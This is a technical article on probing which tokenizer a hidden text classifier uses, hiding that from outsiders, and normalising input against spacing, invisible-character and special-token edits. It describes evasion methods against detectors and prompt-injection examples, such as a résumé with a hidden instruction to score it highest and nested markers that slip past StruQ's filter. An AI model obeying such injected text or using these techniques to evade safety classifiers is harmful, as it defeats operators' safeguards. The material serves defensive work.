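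Even if the tokenizer matches RoBERTa's, the model could be something else. BART, a model from Meta that rewrites or summarises text, splits the sentence about tokenizers into the same tokens as RoBERTa and assigns them the same numbers. Comparing scores for equivalent inputs can't distinguish two models by their tokenizers if the tokenizers are identical.

The choice of candidates also limits the result. The best match of three may be a poor match overall, and many other language models have tokenizers that are sensitive to spaces.

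### How much an unchanged score should count

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine these possibilities. The numbers in this example are assumptions for illustration, not measurements of any service:

- BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 are equally likely at the start, so each has a probability of 1/3.
- The web form strips padding markers with a probability of 0.3.
- If the marker gets through, a RoBERTa classifier masks it with a probability of 0.5. If the classifier doesn't mask it, the score visibly changes.
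- If the marker gets through to BERT or GPT-2, the score always changes.

With RoBERTa, the score stays the same if the form strips the marker, or if the marker gets through and the classifier masks it. With the other two, it stays the same only if the form strips the marker:

P(same score | RoBERTa) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65

P(same score | BERT or GPT-2) = 0.3

Since the starting probabilities are equal, they cancel out:

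P(RoBERTa | same score) = 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.52

The unchanged score raises the probability of RoBERTa from 0.33 to 0.52, leaving almost an even chance that it is one of the others. Different assumptions give different answers:

| Assumptions | Probability of RoBERTa |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.52 |
| Probability of stripping is 0.05 | 0.84 |
| Space before punctuation has already ruled out BERT | 0.68 |
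| BERT ruled out, and GPT-2 ignores the marker with a probability of 0.3 | 0.56 |
| A fourth tokenizer is equally likely and always reacts | 0.42 |

In the fourth row, GPT-2 might ignore the marker because its operator has added a padding token with that spelling.

The assumption about tag stripping makes the largest difference, and a control input can test it. A nonsense word such as "pod", placed in angle brackets, looks like a tag but isn't a special token for any of the candidates. If it changes the score, the form probably doesn't strip tags. If stripping is ruled out, the probability of RoBERTa would be 1 under the original assumptions, but 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or about 0.63, under those in the fourth row. Meng and colleagues don't report such a control.

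Under the same numbers, Scribbr's result doesn't exclude RoBERTa. The probability of a changed score is 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35, with RoBERTa and 0.7 with GPT-2. If the space before punctuation has ruled out BERT, the probability that the model is RoBERTa is still 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.7), or one in three.

### Later work on identifying hidden models

Research since then has mostly dealt with models that generate text. The methods that *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) reviews analyse a model's writing, compare its answers with those of a known model, or use its internal vectors. An outsider who gets one score per message from a classifier has no writing, answers or internal vectors to examine.

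*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) uses a method closer to the score comparison. It replaces words in a query with near-synonyms, measures how the model's output changes, and uses the pattern of changes as a fingerprint. But it turns each output into a vector, which carries much more information than a single score, and it needs a known source model for comparison.

Token counts are a more direct clue to the tokenizer. Many services that sell access to language models report how many tokens each request used, usually for billing. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) tested whether these counts could show that two services were running models from the same family. Chen sent 30 texts to each service and, for each text, subtracted one service's count from the other's. The similarity score was the share of texts with the most common difference.

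For example, if one service reports 10, 14, 21 and 30 tokens and another reports 13, 17, 24 and 35, the differences are 3, 3, 3 and 5. Three of the four differences are the same, so the similarity is 0.75. Subtracting the counts corrects for hidden instructions that add the same number of tokens to every request.

Chen set a threshold of 0.725 using 12 pairs of services, and on those pairs it perfectly separated same-family from different-family pairs. He then applied it to 12 new pairs, but only six gave enough data because some services limited requests or left out the token counts. The method correctly classified two of the four same-family pairs and both different-family pairs.

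The two mistakes involved versions of Qwen and DeepSeek models, with similarity scores of 0.54 and 0.43. Models in one family can have different tokenizers, and the software can add different text around the request, so a mismatch doesn't show that the models are unrelated. The sample is very small, but it clearly shows that token counts can differ within a family. Chen concluded that matching counts are evidence of a shared tokenizer and request format, not of a shared model family.

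His treatment of missing data would also improve tests on classifiers. He recorded a blocked request or missing count as uninformative rather than as a difference. In a padding probe, an error message or a rejected input likewise does not show whether two scores match.

*Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) reports that three unrelated model families seemed to match a hidden model on short prompts because their token counts differed from its own by a constant amount. The match disappeared on longer texts. The intermediary that passes on requests can also change the reported counts.

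Some detectors return token counts along with the score. CheckforAI's *Inference API* lists a token length for each section of text it analyses. If that number comes from the classifier's own tokenizer, an outsider could compare it with the counts from public tokenizers.

Sapling now returns the tokens themselves. Its documentation shows "Here is a sentence." split into five tokens, three of which include the space before the word. This looks like the output of RoBERTa's tokenizer, GPT-2's or many newer ones, but not BERT's. The tokens can't distinguish RoBERTa from GPT-2 on ordinary text, because both split it the same way and Sapling doesn't return the token numbers. The example comes from a current version of the detector, so it isn't evidence about the version Meng and colleagues tested.

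### Limiting what outsiders can learn

The easiest first step is to remove unnecessary outputs. MITRE's *Discover AI Model Outputs* warns that class scores and other outputs that users don't need may help an adversary find weaknesses. Without a list of tokens, though, users can't see which words affected the result. Sapling also returns the character positions where each passage it flags as AI-written starts and ends. An operator can use such positions to highlight passages without revealing how the tokenizer splits them, but users lose the word-by-word detail.

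#### The same score for equivalent inputs

An operator can clean the text so that both inputs in a probe become identical before they reach the tokenizer. The two scores are then the same regardless of which tokenizer the classifier uses, so comparing them gives the outsider no information about the tokenizer. Cleaning also stops the edits it removes from changing the classifier's label.

The cleaning has to cover every difference that a candidate tokenizer ignores. For example, standardising spaces wouldn't hide a BERT tokenizer that lowercases its input, because "Different" and "different" would still get the same score. Lowercasing all text would hide it, but a spam filter might need capitals to recognise spam written in all caps. Deleting tag-like strings can also remove content from legitimate messages, such as a programmer's question about HTML.

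The operator can turn off special-token recognition for typed markers instead of deleting them. The padding probe then changes the score with all three candidates, so it can't distinguish between them.

#### Rounded scores

PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces countermeasures from ATLAS, lists reducing the precision of numerical outputs as one of them. Rounding hides a change when both scores round to the same value. If the true difference d is smaller than the rounding step r, and the scores are equally likely to fall anywhere within a step, the chance of seeing a change is about d / r.

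Suppose an edit changes the score by 0.004. If scores are rounded to two decimal places, comparing one text with and without the edit has a 40 per cent chance of showing the change. An outsider who tries the edit on ten different texts has a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.6¹⁰) of seeing it at least once. If scores are rounded to one decimal place, the chance is 4 per cent for one text and 34 per cent for ten, and it takes about 74 texts to reach 95 per cent.

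Rounding to two decimal places therefore delays the outsider only briefly. Rounding to one is more effective but limits which thresholds honest users can choose. Sapling recommends a high threshold, such as 0.9, when a decision could harm someone. With one decimal place, a displayed 0.9 can mean anything from 0.85 to 0.95, so a customer can't choose a threshold of 0.93.

#### Labels without scores

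If a service returns only labels, an outsider can detect an edit that moves the score by 0.004 only when the text's score is already within 0.004 of the threshold and the edit moves it toward the threshold. Such texts are rare, but an outsider can look for them by changing a text gradually until its label flips. Returning only labels therefore slows an outsider's attempts to infer how the tokenizer works but doesn't prevent them.

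They offer little protection against model extraction. Meng and colleagues discarded the scores in their Sapling queries and trained the substitute on labels alone.

Honest users lose a lot in exchange. A student accused of using AI can't see whether the result was 0.51 or 0.99, and an employer can't set a stricter threshold to avoid false accusations. A service could reduce this loss by adding a few broad categories. Sapling, for example, has the labels "human", "mixed" and "AI", and a separate warning for texts that are under 500 characters or mostly lists. Showing only these labels and warnings would give users some sense of the uncertainty without revealing exact scores, but each extra boundary gives an outsider another place to look for changes.

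#### Query limits

Tokenizer inference needs few queries. One original text and three edited copies are enough to repeat the tests on Sapling, while training the substitute took 2,000 queries. A daily limit can slow the second activity considerably and have no effect on the first. The table uses texts of 1,000 characters and the free allowances that the companies advertise:

| Service | Free allowance | Four probe inputs | 2,000 inputs |
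|---|---|---|---|
| Sapling API | 50,000 characters a day and 250,000 a month | Same day | About 8 months |
| QuillBot | 6 scans a day | Same day | 334 days |
| Scribbr | Unlimited checks | Same day | No waiting time imposed |

QuillBot allows up to 1,200 words per scan. A teacher with 30 essays would need five days to check them with a free account, so its limit on the number of checks already affects ordinary use. Scribbr has the same word limit but doesn't limit the number of checks or require an account.

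Paying removes most of the delay. At Sapling's current price of $0.005 per 1,000 characters, the 2,000 texts would cost $10, close to what Meng and colleagues paid. An outsider can also divide the queries among several free accounts. A service without accounts can limit queries by network address, but everyone at a school may share one address, so a few students could use up the whole school's allowance.

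Caching is a smaller obstacle. It doesn't block the probes, since each edited copy is a different text. But Sapling stores the result for an identical text for three days, which saves honest users from paying twice for the same document. An outsider who resubmits a text to check whether its score varies by itself may therefore receive the stored result. This can leave the outsider unsure whether a tiny difference came from the edit or from small variations in the service's calculations.

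## Normalising the input before classification

An operator can stop many of these edits from changing the score by normalising every message, which means converting it to one standard form, before tokenisation. This works only for the differences that the normalisation rules remove. The rules also remove those differences from legitimate messages, where they sometimes matter.

### The steps and their order

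1. Decode the message from bytes to characters once.
2. Extract the text that a reader would see.
3. Convert it to one Unicode normal form.
4. Remove or flag invisible characters.
5. Standardise spaces and line breaks.
6. Find typed markers and make them harmless.
7. Tokenize the text with marker recognition turned off.
8. Add the system's own special tokens by number.

The order of the steps matters because one step can uncover something that a later step has to handle. For example, a search for markers can miss one that has an invisible character in the middle, so the search has to come after the step that removes invisible characters.

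Decoding comes first because every other step works on characters. In UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, "é" takes two bytes. A program that decodes those bytes as Latin-1, an older encoding, produces "Ã©", and later steps would have to infer the original character.

Web pages also use codes for some characters, such as `&lt;` for an opening angle bracket. A browser decodes these codes once, so the cleaning program should too. If a post about HTML shows readers the four characters `&lt;`, the page's source contains `&amp;lt;`. Decoding that once gives `&lt;`, but decoding it twice gives an angle bracket that no reader saw.

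For HTML, the best choice is a parser that separates tags from text and decodes character codes such as `&lt;` in the same pass. A program that decodes first and removes tags afterwards turns `&lt;pad&gt;` into `<pad>` and then deletes it as a tag, although readers can see it. On a site that displays messages as plain text, readers see the tags too, so the operator should skip tag removal.

The string in the first row below is "Hello, world!" and a padding marker, disguised by several edits. `{ZWSP}` stands for a zero-width space and `{NBSP}` for a no-break space, which prevents a line break. The classifier uses RoBERTa's tokenizer.

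| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Decode | `<p>He{ZWSP}llo ,&nbsp; ｗｏｒｌｄ! &lt;pa{ZWSP}d&gt;</p>` |
| 2. Extract text | `He{ZWSP}llo ,{NBSP} ｗｏｒｌｄ! <pa{ZWSP}d>` |
| 3. Unicode form (NFKC) | `He{ZWSP}llo ,  world! <pa{ZWSP}d>` |
| 4. Invisible characters | `Hello ,  world! <pad>` |
| 5. Spaces | `Hello, world! <pad>` |
| 6. Markers | Same text, with the typed marker recorded |
| 7. Tokenize | 31414, 6, 232, 328, then ordinary tokens for `<`, `pad` and `>` |
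| 8. Add special tokens | 0 at the front and 2 at the end |

A search for `<pad>` would find nothing until after step 4. If the tokenizer recognised the marker in step 7, the result would contain 1, the padding token's number.

This Python code carries out steps 3 to 5 for English text:

```python
import re, unicodedata

HIDDEN = re.compile("[\u00ad\u200b\u2060\ufeff]")
JOINERS = re.compile("(?<=[A-Za-z])[\u200c\u200d]+(?=[A-Za-z])")

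def one_pass(text):
    text = unicodedata.normalize("NFKC", text)
    text = HIDDEN.sub("", text)
    text = JOINERS.sub("", text)
    text = re.sub(r"[^\S\n]+", " ", text)
    text = re.sub(r" ?\n ?", "\n", text)
    return re.sub(r" +,", ",", text).strip()

def clean(text, limit=10):
    for _ in range(limit):
        new = one_pass(text)
        if new == text:
            return text
        text = new
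    raise ValueError("text is still changing")
```

The first list contains only four invisible characters, so an operator would need to extend it. The code removes spaces before commas but not before other punctuation, because French puts a space before colons, question marks and exclamation marks. It keeps line breaks, which often separate a heading or a signature from the rest of a message.

### Choosing between NFC and NFKC

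The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four forms. They differ in which characters they treat as equivalent and in whether they combine a letter with its accent. NFC and NFKC combine them where possible and are the usual choices for a classifier.

NFC merges only encodings that should always look and behave the same. NFKC also merges characters that may look different, such as ordinary letters and the wide letters used in East Asian text:

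| Input | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| e followed by a separate accent | é | é |
| No-break space | No-break space | Ordinary space |
| Wide ｗ | ｗ | w |
| ﬁ as a single character | ﬁ | fi |
| 2⁵ | 2⁵ | 25 |
| 1¼ | 1¼ | 11⁄4 |
| Zero-width space | Zero-width space | Zero-width space |
| Cyrillic е in an English word | Cyrillic е | Cyrillic е |

NFKC undoes more edits than NFC. It turns the decorative bold letters used on social media into ordinary ones, so a spam filter receives the usual tokens for "free". But it also changes 2⁵ into 25. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares it to changing capitals to lowercase, which is useful in some contexts and harmful in others.

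For a general classifier, NFC is the safer default. The operator can add a short list of replacements for wide letters and unusual spaces, which gives much of NFKC's benefit without changing fractions or powers. NFKC suits short inputs such as usernames or spam texts, where mathematical notation is rare.

Unicode normalisation does not change text made up only of ASCII characters (the basic English letters, digits, punctuation and spaces). It therefore leaves doubled spaces, special-token markers typed in ASCII and words split by a space unchanged. It also leaves look-alike letters from other alphabets, which need a separate check, such as flagging words that mix Latin and Cyrillic.

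Unicode normalisation (NFKC) comes before the search for invisible characters because it can turn one invisible character into another. For example, it turns the Hangul filler, a blank character from Korean text, into a different blank character. An operator who removed invisible characters first would have to list both. Normalisation also has to come before the marker search because it turns wide angle brackets into ordinary ones, which can complete a marker.

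### Why cleaning must repeat

Deleting text joins the characters on either side of it, which can create a sequence that an earlier rule should have caught. For example, if a zero-width space separates an "e" from its accent, NFC can't combine them. After the program deletes the space, a second NFC pass turns them into "é".

The same problem can occur when a program joins two clean texts. A message body that starts with a separate accent is already in NFC, but if the program puts it directly after a title ending in "e", the joined text is no longer in NFC. The program should therefore clean the joined text again, or pass the title and body to the tokenizer separately.

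Deleting text can also create a marker. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) includes a filter that handles this, as part of a method for stopping a language model from following instructions hidden in the data it processes. In one example, the model is effectively a classifier that must answer yes or no to whether an email is trying to sell something. StruQ puts its own markers around the instruction and the email, and the filter deletes copies of those markers from the email.

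The markers are `[MARK]`, `(INST)`, `[INPT]`, `[RESP]` and `[COLN]`. The filter deletes each of them, and also `##`, then repeats the whole sequence until a pass changes nothing:

| Text in the email | After pass 1 | After pass 2 |
|---|---|---|
| `[MARK]` | Empty | Empty |
| `[MA[MARK]RK]` | `[MARK]` | Empty |
| `[MA(INST)RK]` | `[MARK]` | Empty |

In the last row, the filter looks for `[MARK]` before it deletes `(INST)`, so it finds the new marker only on the second pass. A filter that stopped after one pass would have created a marker in text that didn't contain one.

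The loop always ends because every pass that changes the text shortens it, but a user can make it slow. Each extra layer of nesting in the second example adds six characters and one pass. A 6,000-character message could have 1,000 layers, and the program would search about 3 million characters for each marker on its list. For a message 100 times as long, it would search about 30 billion. The operator should limit the message length and the number of passes, and reject any message that is still changing after the last allowed pass.

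Decoding should stay outside the loop, because repeating it can produce characters that no reader saw. Rules that add text should also stay outside it. For example, a rule that replaces `&` with `&amp;` would match the `&` in its own output on every pass, so the loop would never end.

### Encoding markers as ordinary text

The operator can delete a typed marker or let the tokenizer split it into ordinary pieces. Splitting is safer because deletion can join the surrounding characters into a new marker. The tokenizer setting for splitting also covers every special token the tokenizer knows, while a deletion filter covers only the strings on its list.

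StruQ needs a filter because it puts the instruction, the email and its own markers into one string, and the tokenizer turns every marker into a special token. A classifier that encodes the message separately doesn't need the filter. Chen and colleagues trace the same weakness to the telephone network, which once sent control signals over the caller's voice line, so people could make free calls by playing a 2600 Hz tone into the phone.

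The filter also damages ordinary text. Chen and colleagues delete `##` because they found that an attacker could sometimes use it in place of `[MARK]`. In Markdown, a formatting language, `##` starts a second-level heading and `###` a third-level one. The filter deletes the first marker and turns the second into `#`, which starts a first-level heading.

The ordinary token `###` may have worked as a substitute for `[MARK]` because the researchers gave `[MARK]` the same starting vector, then adjusted it in training. An operator who adds a special token to a classifier and copies its vector from a common word could create a similar weakness. Turning off marker recognition wouldn't prevent this, because the common word is already ordinary text.

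Slight variations on a marker also pass through the filter. Chen and colleagues tried nine, changing the number of hash signs, the spacing or the capitals, or adding a typo. The most successful variation worked in 96 per cent of attempts on unprotected models and 1 per cent on models with StruQ's training. Since the filter doesn't catch these variations, the improvement came from the training and the reserved tokens.

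A split marker still leaves a few extra tokens in the message. If the tokenizer has no setting for splitting markers, the operator can put a space after the first character, so that `<pad>` becomes `< pad>`. Replacing the brackets with full-width ones is riskier, because a tokenizer with its own NFKC step could turn them back into ordinary brackets.

### What honest writers lose

Some languages need invisible characters. In Persian, the spellings of "a letter" and "names of" differ only by a zero-width non-joiner, which keeps two letters from connecting. The usual Sinhala spelling of "Sri" in "Sri Lanka" contains a zero-width joiner, and other Indic scripts use joiners to choose between forms of a letter group. Khmer writers often put zero-width spaces between words because the script has no visible spaces there.

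Emoji use joiners too. A family emoji can consist of a man, a woman and a girl linked by joiners, and without them it appears as three separate people. The rainbow flag is a white flag joined to a rainbow. If a hate-speech classifier's cleaning step deletes every joiner, the classifier may no longer recognise a symbol that shows whom a message is about.

The Python code above avoids most of this damage by deleting joiners only between unaccented English letters. It still deletes every zero-width space, so it isn't suitable for Khmer. An operator with users in several languages needs rules that depend on the script on either side of each invisible character.

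Spacing carries meaning in some formats. In Python, the indentation of a line can determine whether a command runs every time or only when a condition is true. The cleaning code removes indentation, so a classifier that looks for harmful programs would receive the same text for both versions. A classifier that sorts poems by form would also need their line breaks and indentation. The operator can clean only the text outside passages that the site marks as code or verse.

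Deleting markers mainly harms people who write about language models. "Why does RoBERTa put <pad> after </s>?" would become "Why does RoBERTa put after ?". Splitting the markers keeps the question intact.

### Removing, flagging or rejecting

Removing characters is best when the program can restore the ordinary form and the difference rarely matters, as with a doubled space in an email. But removal discards possible evidence that someone edited the message on purpose. The operator can keep that evidence by recording which characters the program removed and how many.

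Flagging a character leaves the decision to a moderator or a second rule. It suits characters that have both honest and dishonest uses, such as those that reverse the direction of text. If the program removes these, the letters return to their stored order, which may not be the order the reader saw. A flag alone is weak evidence of an attack, because people often copy invisible characters from web pages and documents without knowing it.

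Rejection makes sense for input that the program can't process, such as bytes that aren't valid UTF-8. It is a poor response to characters that many people use. Suppose a site receives 2,000 messages a day that contain joiners in Persian words or emoji, and 20 that contain joiners hiding an abusive word. A rule that rejects every joiner would stop all 20, but 99 per cent of the messages it rejected would be harmless.

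| Response | Suitable cases | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Doubled spaces, zero-width spaces in English words | Changes honest text without notice |
| Flag | Direction controls, joiners in unusual places, typed markers | Someone has to review the flags |
| Reject | Invalid bytes, text still changing after the last pass | An honest user can't send the message |

### Cleaning the training data

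The operator should apply the same cleaning program to the training texts. Otherwise, the classifier may rely on signs that no longer appear in its input. Suppose a detector has learned to treat two spaces after a full stop as a sign of a human writer. In one human-written essay, these double spaces lower the raw difference between the two labels by 1.5, to −0.5, which gives an AI score of 0.38. Cleaning removes the double spaces, so the difference rises to 1.0 and the score to 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector now labels the essay "AI".

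Cleaning only part of the training data creates a new difference between human and AI texts that a classifier can learn. Developers often collect human texts from web pages, which contain no-break spaces and other leftover formatting characters, and AI texts directly from a model. If they clean only the web pages, any unusual character left in the AI texts becomes evidence of AI writing.

After retraining, the operator should choose the threshold again using cleaned texts. The training and live systems should also use the same version of the cleaning program. Unicode guarantees that normalising a text gives the same result in every version from 4.1 onwards that defines all its characters. A recently added character can therefore normalise differently on two servers with different Unicode versions.

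### When the next system receives the original

A classifier may approve the cleaned text while another program receives the original. For example, a spam filter may split a typed marker into ordinary pieces and approve the email, but an email assistant that processes the original with marker recognition turned on will convert the marker into a special token.

Hidden text causes a similar problem. Chen and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who adds an instruction in a very small font to a résumé, telling the language model that screens applications to give the highest score. A classifier that receives only the visible text would miss the instruction, but the screening model would still receive it. Extracting the visible text is the right choice for judging what people will read, but a classifier that protects another program needs all the text that program receives.

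The error can also happen in the other direction. A classifier might receive `<pa{ZWSP}d>`, which isn't a marker, and approve it. If a database later deletes the zero-width space, the next language model receives a complete padding marker.

The simplest solution is to pass on the exact string the classifier approved. When a site has to publish the original, as with a poem or a program, the operator can classify both the original and the normalised version and use the higher score. This doubles the computation and gives harmless messages a second chance to be wrongly flagged. The operator also needs to store the original for appeals, since users can't check a decision about text they never wrote.

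### A test of three whitespace treatments

*VertAttack* (Rusert, 2024) tests an attack that writes important words vertically, with one letter on each line. The attack removes one word at a time to see which removal lowers the classifier's score most, then rewrites that word vertically with spaces and line breaks. It repeats this until the label flips or it runs out of words or time.

Rusert tried three ways of cleaning the result:

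- Simple cleaning leaves at most one space between tokens.
- Segmentation removes the spaces and uses a library to divide the letters into words again.
- Reversal looks for vertical words and writes them horizontally.

The table shows percentage accuracy on short film reviews. Each attack used the scores of the classifier it targeted. A "prepared" attack used scores from a classifier with the same cleaning.

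| Test | BERT | ALBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 85.4 | 84.8 | 88.6 |
| Attack, no cleaning | 6.7 | 14.7 | 25.8 |
| Simple, unprepared attack | 6.7 | 29.7 | 59.8 |
| Simple, prepared attack | 6.7 | 13.6 | 9.4 |
| Segmentation, unprepared attack | 37.8 | 49.2 | 62.8 |
| Segmentation, prepared attack | 10.0 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Reversal | 84.4 | 84.3 | 87.3 |
| Reversal, 5% filler letters | 76.4 | 75.7 | 78.6 |
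| Reversal, 30% filler letters | 39.8 | 40.1 | 40.5 |

Simple cleaning made no difference to BERT, whose tokenizer already discards extra spaces and line breaks. It helped RoBERTa when the attack was not designed with cleaning in mind, but the attack that was designed for it reduced RoBERTa's accuracy to 9.4 per cent, lower than with no cleaning. An operator who tests a cleaning rule only on old attack texts could therefore greatly overestimate its benefit.

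Always guessing the more common label would have been right for 53.3 per cent of the reviews. By that standard, segmentation was useful only for RoBERTa, and only against the unprepared attack.

Reversal restored nearly all the lost accuracy because it undid the specific edit. Rusert then changed the attack by putting random letters in some of the blank spaces around the vertical words. When each available space had a 30 per cent chance of getting a letter, accuracy fell to about 40 per cent.

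But these filler letters made the reviews hard for people to read. Three people labelled each of 100 reviews as positive or negative. The majority was right for 81 of the originals, 77 of the vertical versions and 47 of those with 30 per cent filler. Rusert points out that at least one person was right for 83 of the reviews with filler, but three people guessing at random would do so for about 87. The result for reversal with 30 per cent filler is therefore weak evidence about edits that preserve the message. The 5 per cent version may be more relevant, although the readers were not tested on it.

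Rusert also turned the attacked reviews into images and used character recognition to turn them back into text. This is one way to extract what a reader sees, and it would remove zero-width characters, which don't appear in an image. Accuracy rose from 6.7 to 40.5 per cent for BERT and from 9.4 to 37.7 per cent for RoBERTa, still worse than always guessing the most common label. The recognition software also processed the page in horizontal lines, so it didn't restore the vertical words.

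The poor results for simple cleaning don't apply to doubled spaces, because reducing a doubled space to one restores the original text exactly. Removing the layout of a vertical word, by contrast, leaves scattered letters. Segmentation is more relevant to a word like "char ge", which simple cleaning can't repair. But it can divide unaltered text incorrectly, especially names and slang. Rusert's comparison covers only attacked reviews, so the effect on ordinary messages is unknown.

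### Learned rewriting

In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) trained T5, Google's text-to-text language model, to undo an attacker's edits before classification. They generated the attacked texts with TextFooler, an attack that replaces words. They trained the model to restore each original text from the final attacked version and from every intermediate one, and to leave unedited texts unchanged.

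The classifier stayed the same. The next table gives results for BERT classifiers on film reviews (SST-2) and news articles (AG News). The first row shows accuracy, and the others show 100 minus the attack's success rate, so higher is better in every row.

| Test | SST-2 | SST-2, rewritten | AG News | AG News, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited texts | 92.4 | 92.0 | 94.9 | 94.7 |
| TextFooler (words) | 4.8 | 24.0 | 18.2 | 73.0 |
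| TextBugger (words and letters) | 31.3 | 40.5 | 47.7 | 63.9 |
| DeepWordBug (letters) | 18.6 | 25.3 | 38.9 | 49.7 |

The rewriter reduced accuracy only slightly on ordinary texts, but most attacks on the film reviews still succeeded. TextBugger is the closest of these attacks to spacing edits, because one of its edits inserts a space into a word. The rewriter was trained only on word replacements, but it improved the result against TextBugger by 9 to 16 points. TextBugger also replaces whole words, so the gain against inserted spaces alone is unknown.

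The film-review rewriter also raised RoBERTa's result against TextFooler from 5.0 to 25.1 on the same reviews, but it raised BERT's only from 1.1 to 2.8 on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A single rewriter may therefore not protect every classifier an organisation runs.

Training a rewriter on spacing edits would be easy, because a program can split words at random and use the originals as the correct answers. Gupta and colleagues did something similar, replacing 15 per cent of the words in 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. Pre-training the rewriter to undo those changes improved its results by more than 2.5 points. A rewriter pre-trained on split words might restore "char ge" to "charge".

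Fixed rules are better than the rewriter for doubled spaces and zero-width characters. They always restore the same text and take very little time, while the rewriter can make mistakes and slows down classification. A prediction took 95 milliseconds with the rewriter, compared with 22 for SHIELD, a defence that retrains the classifier. Larger rewriters worked better. Across five attacks on the film reviews, the average result rose from 21.9 with 60 million parameters to 45.9 with 3 billion.

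A rewriter also has its own tokenizer and special tokens, so the operator should clean the text before rewriting and turn off marker recognition in the rewriter's tokenizer too. Gupta and colleagues tested only English, and a rewriter for another language would need a suitable language model.

### Paraphrasing every text

Meng and colleagues went further and prompted the language model Llama 3 8B to paraphrase every text, whether or not anyone had edited it. They paraphrased the training texts as well as the inputs so that the detector would learn from meaning instead of style.

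The paraphrasing cut the share of AI-written texts that evaded detection to below 20 per cent on GROVER, a set of news articles, and below 10 per cent on three other datasets. The one exception was their own rewriting program on GPA, a set of research abstracts. Detection of unattacked texts got worse on all four:

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Human texts flagged before | Human texts flagged after |
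|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROVER, news | 0.917 | 0.609 | 0.148 | 0.643 |
| HC3, questions and answers | 0.995 | 0.944 | 0.006 | 0.100 |
| GPA, research abstracts | 0.994 | 0.981 | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| GPTWiki, Wikipedia introductions | 0.983 | 0.942 | 0.034 | 0.104 |

After paraphrasing, accuracy on HC3 fell by only about 5 points, but the number of human texts wrongly flagged rose from 6 to 100 in 1,000. On GROVER, the detector flagged nearly two thirds of human texts. Meng and colleagues suggest that human and AI articles in that dataset differ little in meaning, so the detector had little left to use once the paraphrasing had removed the differences in style.

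They also tried adversarial training on attacked texts. This worked better than paraphrasing once they had more than 100 examples, but it didn't protect against a new attacker. On GROVER, training on 200 examples from one copy of their rewriting program reduced that copy's success rate to 11.0 per cent. A second copy, which differed only because of randomness in its training, still succeeded 71.2 per cent of the time.

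Paraphrasing would probably remove most unusual spacing, because the language model writes a new text with its own spacing. But an operator can standardise spaces and delete zero-width characters with a few lines of code and fewer false accusations. Meng and colleagues note that special symbols added to a text are easy to filter out. Paraphrasing also puts the user's text in the same request as the operator's instruction, so an instruction in the user's message could change the paraphrase.

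### A modified tokenizer

An operator can also build protection into the tokenizer. According to its model card, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, a classifier that looks for attempts to override a language model's instructions, uses a modified tokenizer meant to resist inserted whitespace and fragmented tokens. The card doesn't explain how the modification works or report its effect separately.

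At a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless English texts, the new version caught 97.5 per cent of attacks, compared with 21.2 per cent for its predecessor. Meta attributes this increase to a change in the training objective, and it also expanded the training data, so the figures are not evidence that the tokenizer helped. Measuring the tokenizer's effect would require training two otherwise identical classifiers, one with each tokenizer, and comparing them on the same edited texts.

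The classifier still accepts only 512 tokens, and Meta recommends checking longer texts in segments. Meta also warns that attackers may develop new methods aimed at the classifier. Operators should load the tokenizer supplied with the model, since the standard tokenizer for the underlying language model may lack the modification.

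## Testing whether the classifier now resists these changes

A cleaning program can work correctly by itself and still fail to protect the classifier, for example because one route into the service bypasses it. The operator therefore needs to test the whole deployed system. In an invariance test, the operator sends the system two versions of a message that should receive the same score and compares the results.

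### Invariance testing

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced this test as part of CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models. The test is adapted from metamorphic testing, which is used for software whose correct output is hard to define in advance. The tester doesn't have to know whether a message is spam, only that an extra space shouldn't change the answer. An operator can therefore use unlabelled messages from the live service, and an auditor can run the test without access to the model's internals.

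In one CheckList test, Ribeiro and colleagues added random web addresses and user names to tweets about airlines. The failure rate ranged from 7.4 to 24.8 per cent across five sentiment classifiers. The team behind Microsoft's commercial classifier had already tested it extensively, but in about five hours with CheckList they found many bugs they hadn't known about.

A tweet failed only if its label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. That rule is too lenient here. An edit that lowers a spam score from 0.52 to 0.46 gets the message past a threshold of 0.5, but it wouldn't count as a failure because the score moved by only 0.06. The operator should count every label change as a failure.

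Karanam and Bhargav (2026) used the same method in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* to test DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on about 200 reviews. Typing errors flipped 1.5 per cent of labels and changes in word order flipped 3.5 per cent. Yet the average change in confidence was 0.0045 for typing errors and 0.0005 for word order, so a small average can hide flips. If confidence means the score of the winning label, a review that goes from 0.9 positive to 0.9 negative shows no change, so it is better to track the score of one fixed label.

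*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists added spaces among the edits that should leave the output equivalent. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) applies metamorphic testing to complete document workflows instead of the language model alone. A classifier also needs metamorphic testing of its complete workflow.

### What each pair should produce

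The expected result depends on what the cleaning step and tokenizer do with the edit:

| Edit | Token numbers after cleaning | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled space, or zero-width space in an English word | Same | Same score, apart from ordinary variation |
| Typed marker with recognition turned off | A few extra ordinary tokens | Small score change, same label |
| Space inside a word | Different | Same label, if training on split words has worked |

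For the first row, the operator should compare the token numbers as well as the scores. If the token numbers differ, the cleaning has failed, even if the message keeps its label.

### Building the test set

| Feature | Values to include |
|---|---|
| Markers | Every special token's marker, at the start, middle and end |
| Copies of each marker | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 |
| Spacing | Doubled spaces, spaces before punctuation, extra line breaks, spaces inside words |
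| Invisible characters | Between words, inside one word, inside many words |
| Length | A few words, a typical message, just below and above the token limit |
| Original score | Near the threshold and far from it on both sides |
| Language | Every language the service accepts |
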